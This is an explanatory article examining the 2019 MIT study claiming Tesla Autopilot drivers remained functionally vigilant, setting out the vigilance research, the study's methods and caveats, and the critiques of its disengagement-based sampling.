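# The MIT claim that Tesla Autopilot drivers stay functionally vigilant, and the case against it

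## What must a driver do while Autopilot steers, and why was inattention expected?

Autopilot is a driver assistance system that Tesla released in October 2015. It maintains the car's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and its position in the lane while the driver supervises. Tesla also sells a separate, more ambitious system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

In April 2019 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Lex Fridman, published a study of Tesla owners filmed during their everyday driving. The team looked at difficult moments around the end of a stretch on Autopilot and reported that the drivers responded in time to every one it examined. It called this "functional vigilance", meaning roughly that drivers noticed what they needed to notice and chose well when to drive and when to supervise. Critics objected to the volunteer sample, to how the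 team chose and judged events, and to the conditions under which the owners used Autopilot.

The claim was striking because research at the time suggested that drivers would become inattentive. Since the 1940s psychologists had found that people get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch, and by 2018 researchers had filmed Tesla drivers letting go of the wheel for a minute at a time.

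### What the car did and what it left to the driver

Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the driver's set speed and slowed the car behind slower traffic. Autosteer used a camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors to detect lane markings and nearby vehicles, and kept the car centred in its lane. Together they provided partial automation, which is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering body SAE International. At this level the system both steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined Autopilot after a driver, Joshua Brown, died while using it in Florida in 2016. It wrote in its *ODI Resume* (2017) that the system needed the driver's "continual and full attention".

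The hardest part of that job was noticing what Autopilot had failed to detect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the Level 2 systems of the time could not reliably identify vehicles crossing the car's path. If the car did not detect a crossing vehicle, the driver might get no alarm.

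The driver also had to decide where to use the system. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions it was designed for. Tesla's manual defined Autosteer's domain as highways with entry and exit ramps, and warned owners against using it on city streets or in construction zones. But Tesla did not enforce the limit. The NTSB pointed out that a driver could switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

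A disengagement is the moment when Autopilot stops controlling the car, and either the driver or the system can initiate it. A driver could cause one by turning the wheel slightly, sometimes by accident. The system could also require the driver to take over immediately when it reached its limits.

Tesla monitored the driver mainly through the steering wheel. The car measured torque (twisting force) on the wheel, and the weight of resting hands was enough to register. If it detected no hands for long enough, it showed an attention reminder to hold the wheel, which escalated if the driver ignored it. According to NHTSA, a chime followed after 15 seconds, then a more pronounced chime after another 10, and five seconds later the car began to slow down in its lane.

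How long a driver could go hands-free before a reminder depended on the software version. In version 7.1, which the Florida car was running, the first reminder came after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph. Below that speed there was usually no reminder. Tesla tightened the limits in September 2016 with version 8. On roads that Tesla classed as preferred, the first reminder came after two minutes above 45 mph (three if the car was following another vehicle) and after ten minutes at 8 to 45 mph. A driver who received three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until the next restart.

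None of this measured where the driver was looking. The NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for attention, because driving is a visual task and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. A driver watching the road intently with both hands in their lap, meanwhile, would get a reminder. Cadillac's 2018 CT6 instead used an infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head. Autopilot did not use a camera to check the driver's attention in the years discussed here.

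### Time on task, and trust

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips on their screens the longer a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published experiments in which people watched a clock-like display for an occasional double step of the pointer. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies. Researchers call this decline in detecting rare signals during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement.

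Mackworth also learned what helps. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce the decline or remove it, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, as *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, recounts. That last result is awkward for a car whose manual asks its driver to stay alert. (A chime is also an interruption, though, and interruptions did help.)

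Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines. They distinguish an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, from the criterion, which is how sure the observer must be before responding. Someone who detects fewer signals may have become less sensitive or just more reluctant to respond. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms along with detections, while a loss of sensitivity makes it harder to keep both misses and false alarms low. The person may also simply have stopped looking for a while. *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes much of the classic decrement to the criterion and confines true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as those in which events come fast and signals are hard to make out.

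Complacency, a different failure, means monitoring automation less than its reliability warrants, usually after it has performed well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance, but they also found that participants detected failures very efficiently when watching the system was their only task, however reliable the automation was. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and similarly concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

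A driver's attention could therefore fail in two ways. The vigilance decrement grows with time on the task and can affect even a conscientious driver who only watches the road. Complacency grows with trust in a reliable machine. It requires something else that competes for the driver's attention, typically a secondary task (anything a driver does that is not driving, such as texting or eating), and a good record that makes it seem safe to attend to that instead. A rest should relieve the vigilance decrement but would do little for complacency, which might well get worse over months of trouble-free use.

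People who knew cockpit automation expected drivers to become inattentive. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, told Scientific American in *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* that pilots struggled to keep following automation that was working well, because watching it was so tiring. He added that a pilot at altitude usually has minutes to recover, while a driver has about one second. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins expected drivers to look for distraction, because they already ate and made phone calls at the wheel and would buy automated cars to do more of it.

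### Hazards in a simulator

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) is the most direct test of the vigilance decrement in automated driving. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. Their detection rate fell steeply as the drive went on, and their reactions slowed. They also rated supervising the car as demanding and stressful. The study was small, with 22 participants and 15 hazards according to *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of driver vigilance experiments.

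The same researchers then ran a larger version with 60 licensed drivers, most of them about 20 years old. Rice University announced the study in *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), two months before the MIT paper appeared. The simulated car held 60 mph on a straight rural road in fog. Every two or four seconds it passed a car waiting at an intersection, and each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second. Roughly one in twenty stuck out a little over a foot into the lane. Participants had to press a button on the steering wheel for those cars and ignore the rest.

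Drivers detected fewer dangerous cars in the second ten minutes than in the first, and the number then roughly levelled off. Over the whole drive, detections fell by about 6 percent in the easiest condition and about 20 percent in the hardest, but with 15 people per condition the researchers could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. False alarms also fell, so part of the change came from drivers becoming less willing to press. But their sensitivity, their ability to tell a dangerous car from a harmless one, declined too. They had handed over their phones and watches beforehand, so distraction by a device cannot explain the decline.

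This is good evidence that diligent people lose some ability to spot hazards within 20 minutes of starting to supervise. It is weaker evidence about how many hazards a Tesla driver would miss. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because earlier researchers had found losses of sensitivity in just this kind of task, with 15 or 30 cars appearing each minute and each visible for an instant, whereas a real driver can often see trouble building for several seconds. It could also understate the problem, because a dangerous car turned up every 38 or 75 seconds on average, far more often than most motorway drivers meet an emergency, and people generally detect signals better when they are frequent.

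### Tesla drivers on English roads

In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (2018), Banks, Eriksson and colleagues recorded twelve people, aged 20 to 49, driving a Tesla Model S on two motorways and an ordinary road in Warwickshire. Each person drove for about 40 minutes with a safety driver beside them. All twelve had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping before. The researchers briefly introduced them to Autopilot and reminded them that they were responsible for the car at all times. They later reviewed the video and counted what happened.

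| What the researchers counted | Occurrences | Drivers involved |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to hold the steering wheel | 20 | 11 |
| Reminder that escalated to a sound | 7 | 5 |
| Confusion about whether Autopilot was on | 5 | 4 |
| Secondary task | 3 | 2 |
| Deliberate test of the system's limits | 2 | 2 |
| "Take over immediately" warning | 2 | 2 |
| Collision warning | 1 | 1 |

This car gave its first reminder after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel, so eleven of the twelve drivers let go for at least a minute. Banks and colleagues reported 21.75 minutes of hands-free time in about eight hours of driving, or under 5 percent. That total equals twenty spells of 60 seconds plus seven further waits of 15 seconds, so it seems to leave out every spell too short to trigger a reminder. The true share was probably higher.

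Hand contact doesn't show where a driver is looking, however, and the team had no eye tracker. One driver went 77 seconds without touching the wheel, missed the visual reminder, and put their hands back only when the safety driver stepped in. On the video, this driver seemed to be watching the world outside the car but had stopped watching the instrument panel. Another driver, hands hovering by the wheel, wondered aloud whether the car would leave the main road by itself, then switched Autopilot off by accident without noticing. Both drivers lost track of what the car was doing, which can happen even when a driver is looking straight ahead.

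The clearest cases of inattention to the road itself came from one driver, who drank coffee for about 11 seconds with both hands off the wheel, in a posture that suggested they weren't paying attention to traffic. The driver also turned round for a few seconds to talk to the experimenter without glancing back at the road.

Banks and colleagues concluded that the design sets drivers an impossible task, and that manufacturers should either leave the driver in charge of steering or speed or remove the driver from the task entirely. A dozen people and three secondary tasks are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the researchers themselves described most of the drivers as taking up the role of monitor. The counts are adequate evidence that drivers take their hands off the wheel when the car lets them and that a visual reminder alone often fails, but they don't measure how often a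 driver would have missed something important.

### What everyday driving might change

Nearly all the evidence available by early 2019 had the same gaps. Only two of the 20 papers in the table of *Underload on the Road* studied driving on real roads, and none included a drive longer than an hour. The table covers a somewhat wider range of automation than Level 2 and includes a few papers from after 2018. The review also excluded experiments in which participants could choose to do secondary tasks, so its findings concern the vigilance decrement much more than complacency.

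A driver's first 40 minutes with the car can't show whether experience will make their behaviour better or worse overall. Banks and colleagues expected the behaviour they saw to get worse as drivers gained experience, and one participant had already remarked on how easy it was to get used to the car. But the researchers also accepted that familiarity might reduce confusion about which mode the car was in.

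The experiments also didn't let drivers choose when to use the automation. In the simulator, the experimenters kept it on for the full 40 minutes. The Warwickshire data came from an earlier study of how people hand over and take back control, so the researchers prompted drivers to do both at set points, a weakness they acknowledged. An owner can take the wheel before a messy junction, or use Autopilot only on an empty motorway. If breaks restore attention, as Mackworth found, an owner who takes over every few minutes may never reach the steep part of the decline. But an owner might also switch the system on when tired, or to answer a message. There was a small hint of the more careful pattern in Warwickshire, where one driver drove manually for the rest of the trip after Autopilot gave a collision warning for a car that was only waiting to turn.

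Researchers needed a naturalistic driving study to find out what owners do with that freedom. Such a study uses cameras and vehicle data to record people during their ordinary driving, without setting them tasks. The NTSB called long studies of this kind essential in 2017, when the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute was running one with Level 2 cars from five manufacturers and Volvo was running another in Sweden. The MIT team recorded Tesla owners in the same way.

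## What did the MIT team record, count and claim?

The recordings came from the MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology study (MIT-AVT), a naturalistic driving study that followed each driver for between a month and more than a year. Fridman's team reported the Tesla results in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), which it posted on an MIT website without peer review. The paper later disappeared from the site. Its abstract and some passages survive in quotations, and journalists and Tesla owners wrote down most of the figures at the time. Their accounts differ in places, but simple arithmetic resolves most of the discrepancies.

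### Three cameras and the car's own data

*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes a recorder that the team built around a single-board computer and hid in the boot of each car. Three webcams filmed the driver's face, the driver's body and the road ahead at 30 frames a second. Some cars had a fourth camera pointing at the instrument panel. The recorder also logged position, motion, sound and the messages sent between the car's components over its internal network. Manufacturers publish little about what those messages mean, so the team saved all of them and decoded what it could afterwards.

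These streams ran at different rates, so the recorder stamped every frame and message with the time from a single clock. Software then lined up the video from all the cameras and matched each frame with the vehicle data closest in time. A person could watch the driver's face, the driver's body and the road side by side and see what the car was doing at that moment. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, which was easily precise enough to time a reaction.

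The team discarded trips with unusable recordings, such as those under 30 seconds long, and trips by anyone who had not consented. Participants could also ask the team to remove particular trips, dates or times. This sensibly protected people who had a camera in their car for a year, but it also let owners withdraw embarrassing drives.

Fridman and colleagues originally planned a more ambitious study than the one that made the news. They wanted to use computer vision to follow drivers' gaze and posture over thousands of miles on Autopilot, because they thought researchers could no longer learn enough by labelling epochs, the short stretches of recording around an event. They still saw a use for human annotation, however, and the 2019 claim relies on people who watched epochs and judged whether the driver had responded in time, not on a measurement of where drivers looked during the rest of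 their time on Autopilot.

### Twenty-one Teslas

MIT-AVT grew to 122 drivers and 29 cars, including 23 Teslas. The 2019 paper used 21 Teslas. Sixteen had first-generation Autopilot hardware and five had second-generation hardware, according to passages from the paper that a Tesla Motors Club forum member copied into the thread *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*.

The number of drivers is less certain. In 2018, when the group had 22 cars, a USA Today story on Consumer Watchdog's website reported 34 owners, some of them couples who shared a car. The number in 2019 was probably similar. The owners had volunteered through flyers, online forums and word of mouth.

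The team collected data for more than three years. Lex Fridman said in *Elon Musk*, a podcast interview with Tesla's chief executive from later in April 2019, that the work had begun when Tesla first released Autopilot. Owners joined at different times. One participant said in a Slashdot comment under *MIT Study*, a summary of the paper by the reader Rei, that the team had installed the cameras in September 2016.

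Together the owners drove 323,384 miles, 112,427 of them (34.8 percent) on Autopilot. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT's AgeLab, said in 2018 that they used it most at highway speeds, with a second cluster between 25 and 45 mph. That cluster suggests they also used it off the highways Tesla intended Autosteer for, although slow highway traffic could also explain it.

The owners drove the Autopilot miles in 26,638 separate stretches, which averaged 4.2 miles, or a little over four minutes at 60 mph. Some stretches must have been much longer, and those would account for a disproportionate share of the miles. Even so, the owners switched Autopilot on and off often, and most stretches probably ended before the vigilance decrement had become large.

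The Slashdot participant's habits were consistent with this. The participant turned Autopilot on whenever the lane had painted lines on both sides. Many of their disengagements were at places they had learned it handled poorly, such as the crest of a hill.

### From a disengagement to a judgement

The team started with disengagements and excluded those that would be hard to annotate accurately. These included all disengagements that happened while the sun was below the horizon, so the results describe daytime driving. The team annotated 18,928 disengagements, which is about 71 percent of the number of stretches of Autopilot use.

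Annotators then checked the epoch around each disengagement for what the team called a tricky situation, meaning a challenging scenario that could have led to harm if nobody had acted. MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019) gave curved roads, other cars and being too close to a wall as examples. The annotators found a tricky situation in 8,729 epochs, or 46 percent. In the others, Autopilot was disengaged with no such danger nearby. The driver might have wanted to leave the highway, which Autopilot could not do by itself for most of the period.

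Finally, several people annotated each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. According to Business Insider, the team counted a response as late if the driver took more than one second to react. That limit is strict, but applying it requires deciding when a curve or a slowing car began to call for a reaction, and the team described its annotation as subjective.

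### Two abilities under one name

*MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, Edward Niedermeyer's article in The Drive, quotes the definition of functional vigilance. Functional vigilance combines detection, which is the driver's ability to notice critical signals, with self-regulation, which is the ability to choose well when and where to drive manually or supervise Autopilot.

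Psychologists had measured detection since Mackworth's clock experiments. Those experiments had no equivalent of self-regulation, but it could keep even an owner who is mediocre at detection out of trouble.

There is a good case for including self-regulation in functional vigilance, because safety depends on how well the driver and the car together handle difficult moments. Choosing well when to use Autopilot contributes to that as much as noticing hazards does. But including it makes the result hard to compare with the older research. An owner could be functionally vigilant and still become worse at spotting hazards after 20 minutes of watching, so the MIT finding would not contradict the simulator experiments even if it were true of every Tesla driver.

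The annotated categories also don't separate the two abilities. An owner who takes over before a sharp curve may have seen the car begin to struggle, or may take over there every morning out of habit. Because every epoch surrounds a disengagement, the annotators judged how drivers left Autopilot but not whether they should have switched it on, which is the other half of self-regulation.

### No late responses

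The annotators found no slow responses and no missed signals. They judged that in nine out of ten tricky situations the driver had anticipated the problem and acted before it could develop. The shares below come from Rei's summary and the counts from MobileSyrup. The separate figures for rapid and other responses are calculated from the shares.

| Annotators' judgement | Situations | Share of 8,682 |
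|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory response | 7,869 | 90.6% |
| Rapid, timely response | about 390 | 4.5% |
| Other | about 425 | 4.9% |
| Slow response or missed signal | 0 | 0% |

This breakdown of drivers' responses totals 8,682, which is 47 fewer than the 8,729 tricky situations in the abstract, apparently because the team left out the cases in which the car itself acted. MobileSyrup reported 7,869 cases in which the driver reacted before the situation became a problem, 813 in which the driver had to correct it rapidly, and 47 in which the vehicle made the correction. The two driver figures add up to 8,682. The percentages also fit this explanation, since 7,869 is 90.6 percent of 8,682 but 90.1 percent of 8,729.

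Those 47 cases would be interesting to see, because a driver who has stopped paying attention is more likely to let the car act first. Business Insider reported that drivers responded late in none of the 8,729 situations, so the annotators presumably didn't judge the drivers late in these cases either.

MobileSyrup seems to have merged the rapid and "other" responses and called them all rapid, since the two groups add up to its 813, give or take a few for rounding. Neither it nor Rei explained what "other" meant. The annotators evidently did not classify these responses as anticipatory, rapid, slow or missed. Perhaps the driver's action had no clear connection with the hazard, or the timing was hard to read from the video, but that is a guess. The "other" group is slightly larger than the rapid one, so the missing definition leaves a gap in what is known about the results.

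The mix of responses affects how much we can infer from the zero about drivers' reactions. A laboratory test presents a signal and waits to see whether the person responds. Only the rapid responses, about 390, clearly resemble that. In the anticipatory cases the driver acted early, which is better driving but doesn't show how quickly they would have reacted to something unexpected.

The true failure rate could be above zero even though the team counted no failures. If the 8,729 tricky situations were independent of one another, a count of zero would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a driver failing to respond in time in up to about one situation in 2,900. For the 390 rapid responses alone, the limit is about one in 130. The real uncertainty is larger because the situations came from a few dozen people, and one person's responses tend to resemble each other. These limits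 also assume that the annotators made no mistakes.

### Exploration and imperfection

The team's two main conclusions were that owners chose to use Autopilot for a significant share of their miles, and that they did not appear to trust it so much that their functional vigilance significantly degraded. The second conclusion implies a comparison, but the annotated epochs all came from Autopilot use. Without a matching set of tricky situations from the same owners' manual driving, the data can show that responses were timely but not whether Autopilot had made them slower.

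The researchers called their results surprising, since earlier work on people who monitor automation had predicted otherwise. They offered two hypotheses to explain them.

One was exploration, in which owners tried Autopilot on all kinds of roads, including roads outside its operational design domain, and so learned where it failed. The Slashdot participant's remark about hills is a small example. Niedermeyer objected that the NTSB had treated the freedom to use Autopilot on such roads as a contributor to Joshua Brown's death. Both could be right, because trying the system in unsuitable places may teach many drivers its limits and kill a few of them. A study of 21 cars would probably record the learning but no deaths.

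The other hypothesis, which the team thought might well be the critical one, was that Autopilot's imperfection kept owners from trusting it too much. On average, owners met a tricky disengagement every 9.2 miles of daytime Autopilot driving. The team contrasted this with mature automated systems, in which something may go wrong once every two weeks or less often. Experimenters usually raise the failure rate to save time, for example to one failure every 3.5 or 30 minutes. At 60 mph, 9.2 miles takes about nine minutes, so by this measure the owners' experience was closer to a laboratory experiment than to using a mature system.

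The 9.2-mile figure measures how often drivers left Autopilot near something difficult, not how often Autopilot failed. In most of these situations the driver took over before anything had gone wrong, and nobody knows how often Autopilot would have handled the situation itself. Cautious owners would take over often even if the system were quite capable.

Rei pointed out that if the imperfection hypothesis is correct, Tesla's drivers may get worse as the system gets better. The team suggested that a successful driver assistance system might be one that is "far from perfect" and communicates its imperfections effectively. It also acknowledged earlier findings that some people keep relying on automation even when it often fails, so frequent mistakes would not keep everyone alert.

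### The limits the team set on its claim

The paper contained five explicit caveats:

- Nobody could use the findings directly to infer safety, because a statistical analysis of crashes would need a much larger dataset.
- The findings might not apply to other drivers or other versions of Autopilot.
- They left out challenging situations in which Autopilot stayed on.
- They depended on human annotation of the critical signals.
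- They did not imply that systems for managing drivers' attention would be useless. Such systems could still be highly beneficial.

Tesla's own figures illustrate the first caveat. Teslarati's *Tesla MIT study concludes that drivers maintain vigilance when using Autopilot* gave the company's accident rate on Autopilot in the last quarter of 2018 as one per 2.91 million miles. The MIT owners drove about 4% of that distance on Autopilot. Niedermeyer pointed out that the dataset contained no crashes, but at Tesla's rate a sample this size would usually contain none, even if its drivers were not unusually attentive.

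The third caveat limits the claim most. An owner could look at a phone, fail to notice the car ahead braking, and avoid a crash only because Autopilot slowed down in time. With no disengagement, the annotators would never see the lapse.

Outside the list, the team made a larger concession than any of the five. It wrote that some people may over-trust a technology however it is designed, and that the minority who misuse Autopilot might be large enough to significantly offset the vigilance of the majority across the whole fleet. According to Niedermeyer, the team also mentioned that Tesla owners tend to be tech-savvy, that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers, and that safety problems might appear over longer periods.

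These limits make the claim much narrower than the abstract's statement that drivers were functionally vigilant "in all cases". The claim is that a few dozen volunteers, driving early versions of Autopilot in daylight, responded in time whenever Autopilot disengaged near something the annotators considered tricky.

### Release and promotion

The study became public in early April 2019, and some news coverage soon left out its limits. MIT's web page said that drivers "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance". MobileSyrup wrote that MIT had determined that Tesla drivers still maintain a high degree of functional vigilance, and described the 7,869 anticipatory responses as 7,869 drivers. Teslarati wrote that the data came from over a billion miles of driving. The paper gave that figure only as background, as the distance all Tesla owners had driven on Autopilot. It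 is almost 9,000 times the Autopilot mileage in the dataset. Business Insider, however, explained that the results did not extend to all Autopilot users and said why.

Musk quoted the study on Twitter. Niedermeyer called the quotation extremely selective, because Musk repeated the finding of high vigilance but left out the researchers' warnings against drawing broad conclusions about safety. Niedermeyer did not blame the researchers for that, although he thought they should have expected it.

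Anima Anandkumar, then director of research at the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that Fridman submit the work for peer review. Fridman blocked her on Twitter, according to Niedermeyer, who disclosed that Fridman had blocked him too and that this had affected his view of the research. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who has advised NHTSA, called the study "deeply flawed" and criticised its methods and small sample.

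The paper was not peer reviewed. Reviewers would probably have asked for a definition of "other", an explanation of the 47 corrections by the vehicle, and a measure of how often the annotators disagreed before they settled on an answer. The counts may still be correct, and review would not have made the sample of 21 cars representative of all Teslas.

Tesla offered Fridman an interview with Musk. Fridman introduced the podcast by saying that Tesla had never funded his research and that he had never owned a Tesla or Tesla stock. He described his sample to Musk as "just a small subset" and asked whether the results would hold for drivers in general. Musk didn't really answer. He expected Autopilot's rapid improvement to make the question moot very soon, and said he would be shocked if human intervention did not make the car less safe by the following year at the latest.

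Musk and Fridman also disagreed about cameras that monitor the driver. Musk thought such monitoring made sense only while a system was no more reliable than a person. Fridman, whose study had found no late responses, still believed the cameras would probably help in both the short and the long term.

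## Could the annotation have caught an inattentive driver?

The annotators found no late responses in the epochs they watched, but every epoch surrounded a disengagement. If an owner looked at a phone while Autopilot braked for the car ahead, Autopilot stayed on and there was no epoch to annotate. The annotators could catch an inattentive driver only if the lapse ended in a disengagement and they recognised the response as late.

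### Hazards that pass without a disengagement

Any moment on Autopilot falls into one of four categories, depending on whether there is a hazard and whether Autopilot disengages around that time. The team counted two of these categories.

| | Autopilot disengaged | Autopilot stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Tricky situation nearby | 8,729 epochs | Not counted |
| No tricky situation nearby | 10,199 epochs | Not counted |

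The top right cell includes hazards that the driver misses and Autopilot handles. It also includes hazards that an attentive driver watches and deliberately leaves to Autopilot, so even a full count of the cell would not equal the number of misses. But nobody can calculate what share of all hazards the owners missed without that count.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose the owners meet 10,000 hazards and miss 5 percent of them, or 500. They take over for all 9,500 hazards they notice. Only 1 percent of the misses, or five, end in a disengagement, perhaps because Autopilot shuts off or because the driver looks up late and grabs the wheel. The annotators then see 9,505 epochs, five with a miss. Even if they judged every epoch correctly, they would report a miss rate of about 0.05 percent, a hundredth of the true rate.

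The size of the error depends on two probabilities. Call *a* the probability that a missed hazard ends in a disengagement, and *b* the probability that a noticed one does. Then:

observed odds of a miss = true odds of a miss × *a*/*b*

In the example, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 1, so true odds of 500 to 9,500 become observed odds of 5 to 9,500. If the owners took over for only a quarter of the hazards they noticed, the annotators would see five misses among 2,380 epochs, or 0.21 percent, still far below the true rate of 5 percent. The method gives the right answer only when *a* equals *b*. Nobody has measured either probability for the MIT owners, but *a* is probably smaller, because drivers who notice a hazard have a reason to take over and drivers who miss it do not.

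Experimenters who plant the hazards avoid this problem because they know how many there were. In the 2018 simulator study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, participants detected about 80 percent of the hazards at the start of the drive and only 50 percent by the end, as Greenlee told Inside Science. If the experimenters had kept only the hazards to which someone responded, the detection rate would have been 100 percent throughout, with no visible decline.

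The best chance of seeing an inattentive driver on a real road is when the car ends Autopilot by itself, because the driver doesn't choose the moment. In the MIT recordings, the car initiated only 0.5 percent of nearly 20,000 disengagements, or about 100, according to *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, 2018). Della Cava took the low figure as a sign that the owners weren't abusing the system, since abuse would have triggered warnings to take back control. That is reasonable, but the low figure also means that the recordings offered very few chances to catch an inattentive driver this way.

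The vehicle made the correction in 47 tricky situations, which is also 0.5 percent of 8,729. These may be the same kind of event, but no account of the study confirms it.

Researchers can study disengagements of this kind directly. In *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer selected disengagements initiated by the automation and measured how drivers' gaze and control of the car changed from moment to moment. That design still leaves out hazards during which the automation stays on, but the selection of events doesn't depend on the driver's alertness.

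### What a takeover does show

The MIT team had good reason to study disengagements, because ending Autopilot is the main thing a supervising driver can do about a hazard. A driver who does so before a problem develops has almost certainly been paying attention at that moment. Annotators judged that this had happened in nine out of ten tricky situations, which someone who believed that owners routinely ignored the road would not have predicted.

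The selection problem is also smaller for the hazards that matter most. If Autopilot can't handle a situation, a driver who ignores it will usually either grab the wheel late or hit something. A late grab ends Autopilot and creates an epoch, so *a* would be close to 1 for these hazards. The misses that leave no epoch are mostly those that Autopilot or luck made harmless. A defender of the study could say that these misses don't matter, because the driver and the car together coped.

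This is a fair reply about whether the owners came to harm during the study, but a weaker one about whether they were vigilant. An owner who looks away for ten seconds is just as inattentive if the car ahead happens to keep moving, and it may stop the next time.

A takeover can also have little to do with danger. *Arguing Machines* (2017), an earlier paper from Fridman's group, used 6,500 Autopilot disengagements as possible signs that a driver had felt uncomfortable enough to take control. But *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) examined 525 takeovers by eight Tesla drivers in MIT-AVT and found that most were uneventful. After 324 takeovers, the car continued at about 63 mph with little braking or steering. In 221 cases, or 42 percent, the car reached a slip road or a smaller road within a minute, so many drivers were probably preparing to leave the highway.

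Some disengagements may be accidental. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) used 98 trips by two MIT-AVT drivers and found that even small steering movements and changes of speed ended Autopilot. One of the Warwickshire drivers had accidentally switched it off in the same way.

These ordinary takeovers could inflate the count of anticipatory responses. The examples of tricky situations included curved roads. Yang and colleagues sorted the Autopilot takeovers into five groups and found that, in every group, the road was already curving before more than half of the takeovers. An owner who takes over for an exit just before a bend may seem to have anticipated trouble with the bend. The takeover is still some evidence of attention, since the owner was at least awake and watching for the exit, but it is poor evidence of how they would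 have handled a surprise.

The team might have been able to choose epochs without relying on the driver. In *Arguing Machines*, they trained a second neural network to steer and tested whether its disagreements with Autopilot could identify challenging moments. The two systems can disagree even while the driver is looking at a phone, so annotators could have watched a sample of those moments, including those when Autopilot stayed on, and recorded what the driver was doing.

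### More drivers, but the same gap

ADAS-TO, a newer collection of takeovers, has slightly fewer events than the MIT sample but covers far more drivers and kinds of car. Wang and Zhou (2026) presented it in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. It contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, including four Teslas. The recordings come from cars running software based on openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The software drove some of the cars and only logged the manufacturer's own system in others. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after a disengagement.

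Drivers had begun to brake or steer before the system disengaged in 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved either action, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake usually ends the assistance, so in many of these cases the recorder captured the pedal moving and then the system switching off. That order indicates who ended the automation, but not how long the driver had been watching the problem. It is consistent with the anticipation that the MIT annotators reported, but a driver who looked up at the last moment and stamped on the brake would produce the same order.

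Like the MIT sample, Wang and Zhou's dataset starts from disengagements, so it leaves out episodes without one. It also has no video of the driver. For one analysis, however, the researchers searched the full drives for episodes in which the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead while the assistance stayed on. They compared 1,268 of these with 619 episodes that led up to a takeover.

They then calculated how much faster the gap was closing, relative to its size, than it would under a model of ordinary human braking. The larger this excess, the more likely a disengagement was in the next quarter of a second. An excess of 0.01 per second raised the odds by about 20 percent (95 percent interval 11 to 31 percent). This supports the defence of the MIT method, because it suggests drivers tend to step in when the car brakes less than a person would.

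The annotation doesn't provide a miss rate, because the researchers picked at most two comparison episodes for each takeover, and such a sample can't show what share of all such episodes drivers responded to. They also chose comparison episodes in which the driver had touched nothing, and without a view of the driver's face they couldn't tell calm supervision from inattention. MIT-AVT did film the face, so its recordings could have provided that view.

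### Judging what counts as late

Even when an epoch contained a lapse, the annotators could miss it. The vehicle data show exactly when the driver braked or steered, but an annotator had to decide when the one-second limit began. If the annotator started timing when the brake lights ahead became obvious, a driver who missed the first two seconds of slowing traffic could still pass.

In the 7,869 anticipatory cases, which made up most of the sample, the driver acted before the problem developed, so there was no interval to measure and the response by definition could not be late. The one-second limit could matter only in the remaining 813 cases.

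A fixed limit also suits some hazards better than others. Naturalistic studies cited by Wang and Zhou found that the moment drivers start to brake is better explained by the urgency of the approach than by a fixed reaction time. One measure of urgency is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A driver 40 metres behind another car and gaining at 5 metres per second has eight seconds, so a one-second delay uses an eighth of the time available. At 20 metres per second, the same delay uses half of the two seconds available.

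A prompt response doesn't mean that the danger has passed, either. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance ended. In 78.5 percent of them, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. Most takeovers were not close calls, though, since time to collision dropped below two seconds in only 142 of the 3,662 with a usable measurement, or about 4 percent. Figures like these would have shown how much time the MIT owners had left when they acted, which the label "timely" does not.

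The annotators may also have known how each situation ended, which could have made it harder to call a response late. Each epoch ran from before the disengagement to after it, and the dataset contained no crashes, so anyone who watched to the end saw a safe outcome. The team could have avoided this by ending each clip when the driver acted, but the published accounts don't describe this step.

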